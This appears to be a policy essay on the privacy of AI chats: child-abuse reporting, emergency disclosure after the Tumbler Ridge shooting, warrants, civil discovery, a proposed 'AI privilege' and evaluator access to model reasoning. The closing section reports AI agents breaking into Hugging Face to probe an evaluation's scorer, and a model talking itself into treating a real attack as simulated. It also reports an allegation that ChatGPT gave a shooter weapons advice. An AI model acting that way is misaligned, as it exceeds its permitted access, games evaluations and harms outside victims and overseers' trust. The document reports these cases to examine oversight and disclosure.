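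| How Anthropic classifies the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the hash of a known image | 12,614 | 84% |
| New material found by a classifier | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1% |
| Difference from the stated total, unexplained | 254 | 2% |

Hash matching involves little judgement because somebody has already classified the original image. The 2,018 classifier reports are more likely to be wrong, since a classifier has to tell abuse from a parent's photograph of a rash. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that a person review what the software finds before the provider reports it.

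Whether a company employee has opened a user's file can also affect whether police need a warrant to open it. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported after a hash match, because no Google employee had looked at them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2020, so a user's protection depends on which ruling applies.

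The provider decides how much to put in a report and may include the complete communication. OpenAI recommends including enough of a chat to establish its meaning and leaving out unnecessary personal data. If someone emailed the clinic an abusive image, a report following this recommendation would contain the image and the surrounding messages, but not the rest of the inbox. The provider must then preserve the reported material for a year.

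A zero data retention contract with a clinic can't override a provider's duty to report and preserve illegal images it knows about, because a contract doesn't release the provider from criminal law. OpenAI therefore makes an exception for flagged images. This exception is partly voluntary, because OpenAI chose to run the scanner that flags them.

### Threats to life

The Stored Communications Act, in the U.S. Code (2018), generally forbids the services it covers from knowingly giving the contents of communications to anyone else. But a provider may disclose them to a government body if the provider believes "in good faith" that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception is a general standard, and it does not oblige the provider to disclose anything.

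Congress also loosened the Act's standard in 2002, replacing the requirement of a reasonable belief in an "immediate" danger with a good-faith belief in a danger that need not be immediate. The need for disclosure "without delay" still implies some urgency, but a provider that tells the police only about imminent attacks may be applying a stricter test than the law requires.

Another exception lets a provider give the police content that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appears to concern a crime. This fits the case of an engineer who comes across a confession while repairing a server, but it fits a safety monitor poorly because the provider built the monitor to look for such content.

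Voluntary warnings are also difficult under zero data retention. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would know only that a clinic's account had produced a severe alert about violence, not what the threat was or who made it. The clinic would have to decide whether to call the police, taking its own professional duties into account.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people at home and at a secondary school before committing suicide. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the shooter had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact Canada's national police,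 the RCMP, until after the shooting.

OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that its threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canadian ministers that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The second wording is narrower because someone can pose an imminent risk without planning an attack in a chat.

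O'Leary described several changes and promises:

- OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.
- Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases.
- The company would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence.

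She added that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the criteria had changed. "Several months" before February falls between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI might have found the account in time if it had reviewed its old flags under the new criteria straight away.

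The government later asked the company to review previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). The company can do this only if it has kept the conversations, as with Anthropic's search of its contractor chats.

OpenAI's system for catching returning users also failed, missing a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI discovered after police named the shooter. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a new media report alleging that ChatGPT had given the shooter advice on weapons accessories and taken part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If that is right, some of the most alarming conversations may have taken place after the ban. If a company closes a dangerous user's account without telling anyone, the user can move to an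 account that nobody is watching.

### Lower and higher thresholds

The argument for a lower threshold is that people can die if a provider fails to warn the police, while the police can check an unnecessary warning and drop it. The police may also know things the provider doesn't. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that local police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's reviewers saw only violent writing and the police knew only about the visits and the guns, but the two together would have been considerably more worrying.

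OpenAI justified a high threshold by saying it had to weigh the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of involving the police unnecessarily. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any such system will have false positives. He pointed to automated reports of child pornography that had implicated parents who photographed their child in the bath.

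Suppose that in one year 50 users discuss a killing they really intend to commit. These figures are invented.

| Criteria | Attackers referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| Flexible | 35 | 20,000 | 0.17% |
| Flexible, and police act only if their own records also raise concern | 20 | 200 | 9.1% |

The flexible criteria identify 25 more attackers but lead to about 800 more referrals of innocent people for each one. The last row shows what would happen if the police had worrying records on 20 of the 35 attackers and on 1% of the others. They would then visit about as many innocent people as under the strict criteria and find twice as many attackers. The 1% figure is probably too low, because people in a mental health crisis are more likely both to write alarming things and to have had contact with the police.

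Even in that favourable case, the police receive private conversations from 20,000 harmless people. The provider could reduce the intrusion by first sending only a name and a category of concern, then sending the conversation only if the police find something in their own records. A name marked "possible violence" is still damaging if the police keep it, so rules would also need to limit how long they can keep it.

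A mistaken referral is also much harder to reverse than a mistaken ban. Restoring an account corrects most of the harm, but an apology cannot do the same after armed officers have visited someone's home. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with violence, but the reversals show that a provider can make tens of thousands of enforcement mistakes in six months.

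On balance, the Tumbler Ridge case supports dropping the requirement that a user specify a target and a time, because few attackers will state both. It doesn't show that the police should receive every violent fantasy, since most people who write them presumably never act on them. Nor does it show that a referral would have prevented this shooting.

Canadian critics object more to companies setting the threshold. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law group at the University of Ottawa, complains that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. Federal ministers threatened to change the law if OpenAI did not act quickly (Castanet, *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*). British Columbia and a school district have since sued the company for allegedly failing to warn the police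 (The Boundary Sentinel, *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police before Tumbler Ridge*). In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

A law modelled on the duty to report child abuse material would be hard to write. An abusive image is illegal in itself, and software can match it with a known copy, but a novelist or a murderer could write the same violent paragraph. If the law punished only missed warnings, companies would protect themselves by reporting far too many people. A law could more easily require providers to publish their criteria, have trained people make the decisions, and report each year how many users they referred and how many referrals the police found useful.

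American law already has a limited version of that last requirement. The attorney general must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Department of Justice received voluntary emergency disclosures from, and summarise the basis for the disclosures in investigations that closed without charges. The count leaves out disclosures to local police and other countries.

### What police can demand

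A prosecutor can compel a provider to disclose information under the Stored Communications Act, which sets different requirements for different kinds of data.

| What the government wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Content that a communications service has stored for up to 180 days | A warrant |
| Older content, or content with a "remote computing service" | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer, which a court can delay |
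| Name, address, session times and payment details | A subpoena, with no notice to the customer |
| Preservation of whatever the provider already has | A request, without a judge |

In practice, large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for all content since a 2010 appeals court decision. But an agency can extend a short retention period by sending a preservation request. If the request arrives on day 29 of a 30-day retention period, the provider must keep the data for another 90 days, and for 90 more if the agency renews the request. A conversation the user expected to be deleted after a month could therefore still exist on day 209.

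How the Act applies to chatbots is uncertain. Stanford CIS (2026) examined an affidavit for a warrant to OpenAI and found that the government treated prompts and responses as stored communications but did not make clear which kind of service it considered OpenAI to be. The classification could matter a great deal because the Act's ban on disclosure by remote computing services covers content that the provider may access only to supply storage or processing. If a provider's terms let it read chats for its own purposes, the ban might not apply, so a clause permitting safety monitoring could also weaken users' protection against other disclosures.

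The constitutional question is also unsettled, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. In *United States v. Kim*, a federal judge in Manhattan refused in June 2026 to quash a warrant for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT records. Best Lawyers reports that the defendant may still claim privilege over particular items. It also argues that the Supreme Court's decision the same month in *Chatrie v. United States* weakens the government's claim that users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system.

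Police can sometimes get a user's conversations without going through the provider. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which officers found incriminating ChatGPT conversations on a suspect's phone after he gave them the passcode and agreed to a search. Encryption at the provider and short retention periods don't protect copies on a user's own device.

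Police who serve a warrant on the provider could get material that isn't on the device. If the provider stores the clinic agent's reasoning, police with a broad enough warrant could use the agent's guess about a woman's pregnancy as evidence about her, even though she never wrote it and doesn't know it exists.

### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

A civil lawsuit can reach stored conversations, as in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. The newspaper sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted.

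The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary developer access. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored content to preserve. From that September, OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. The court considered even those chats useful, because ordinary uses of ChatGPT could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

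The chats had identifiers removed, and a protective order limited who could read them and for what purpose. Even so, few people in the sample would have expected a newspaper's lawyers to receive their conversations.

Other litigants may find it harder to get chats from a provider. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Stored Communications Act probably bars civil subpoenas to AI companies for the content of subscribers' chats. A husband in a divorce case, for example, probably couldn't get his wife's chats from OpenAI, though he could ask the court to make her produce them. The newspaper's case differed because it was suing OpenAI itself over how its product behaved.

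A provider's promise to keep a log only for safety does not bind a court. A litigant can still argue that the log is relevant to a copyright, fraud or child custody case. The most dependable protection is to delete the content before anyone asks for it. If the provider keeps the content, encrypting it with the customer's key at least means that a court has to involve the customer.

### *Heppner* and the proposed "AI privilege"

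Privilege lets people keep certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence. *United States v. Heppner*, before Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2026), tested whether it covers a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner had used Claude to prepare material about his defence, which he later gave to his lawyers.

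Judge Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential, since Anthropic's terms allowed it to retain user data and disclose it to others. A separate protection for documents that lawyers prepare for litigation didn't apply either because, as PYMNTS explains, Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction.

The ruling concerned a consumer account, and a court might treat a law firm's business account differently if the contract kept the content confidential. The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI-assisted preparation of a plaintiff representing herself, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and not another person.

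Confidentiality still matters for safety monitoring, because the more freely a provider's terms let employees read and share chats, the easier it is to argue that the chats were never confidential. A narrow rule on human review could therefore support a user's claim to confidentiality in court, as well as limiting what employees read.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, during the dispute over the newspaper's request. He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or lawyer. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a professional, often because they can't afford one. Someone who fears that a prosecutor will read her questions may not ask whether her medication is safe or whether her employer is breaking the law.

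But unlike a doctor or lawyer, a chatbot has no professional duties or licence to lose, and it serves many people at once. People use it for everything from legal strategy to shopping lists, so a privilege covering every chat would hide a great deal of ordinary evidence, including evidence that could clear an innocent defendant.

A legal privilege for users' chats with AI could also protect the provider from scrutiny. In a lawsuit over a harmful answer, the chats may be the best evidence of what the model did. If the company could invoke the privilege, it could withhold them in the name of its users' privacy. Any privilege should therefore belong to the user, who could waive it, and should not stop an injured user or a victim's family from obtaining the relevant conversation.

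A privilege would not necessarily limit monitoring either. It governs mainly what a court may compel or admit as evidence, so the provider's classifiers could scan just as much as before. Existing privileges have exceptions for people who seek help with a crime, and many American states require or allow therapists to warn potential victims. If an AI privilege had similar exceptions, the provider in the Tumbler Ridge case would have faced roughly the same decision.

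A narrower law seems more promising. It could bar unrelated civil cases from using content that a provider keeps only for safety monitoring as evidence, and require prosecutors to get a warrant for it in every case. It could also give stronger protection to conversations in which someone seeks medical or legal advice. This would address the main unfairness, that a user loses privacy in court because the provider was trying to prevent harm.

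### Showing a model's reasoning to outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually want to know what a model did and why, so they need its reasoning more than users' identities. In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation of the reasoning, behaviour and collaboration of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Network records could show the break-in but would provide little evidence of that motive.

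These agents were part of an internal test, so their reasoning should have contained few customer secrets. But it could still include files and passwords from the systems they entered. Someone investigating a break-in may therefore need to protect the victims' data, even if no customer used the model.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing this. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match the commitment. These evaluators could notice problems that never reach a published report, but they may work close to live systems that process customers' data. Customers need to know whether the evaluators can open real conversations and whether Anthropic's access feed, which reports when employees view content, would also report when evaluators do.

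Members of Congress have also asked to see model reasoning. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, Representative Greg Casar asked the company for the logs, the task prompts and what the models' reasoning traces showed. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called its answer insufficient and asked it to publish METR's findings in full.

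According to a passage Casar quotes from Anthropic's reply, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards would have prevented this, but Casar argues that outsiders can't test that assurance while the company withholds the logs. The objection is fair, but publishing the logs in full could expose the victims' data and give attackers a worked example. METR could instead read the full traces and publish its findings with short, redacted extracts.

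Existing law gives customers some protection if evaluators ask for their conversations. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, the provider needs the customer's consent or another exception to disclose them to an outside evaluator, just as it does for the police. The exceptions for content do not include a request from a member of Congress. If the clinic's data fall under HIPAA, an evaluator working for the provider would normally have to sign an agreement limiting its use of them. In Europe, the provider would also need a legal ground under the GDPR.

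These laws leave much of the practical detail to contracts. A provider could give evaluators invented or internal transcripts first, and real ones only when evaluators can't answer their question without them. It could protect the real transcripts with the safeguards that suit its own reviewers, such as masked names, a ban on copying and a log of each view. An evaluator checking whether the clinic's agent exceeded its instructions would seldom need to know who the patient was.
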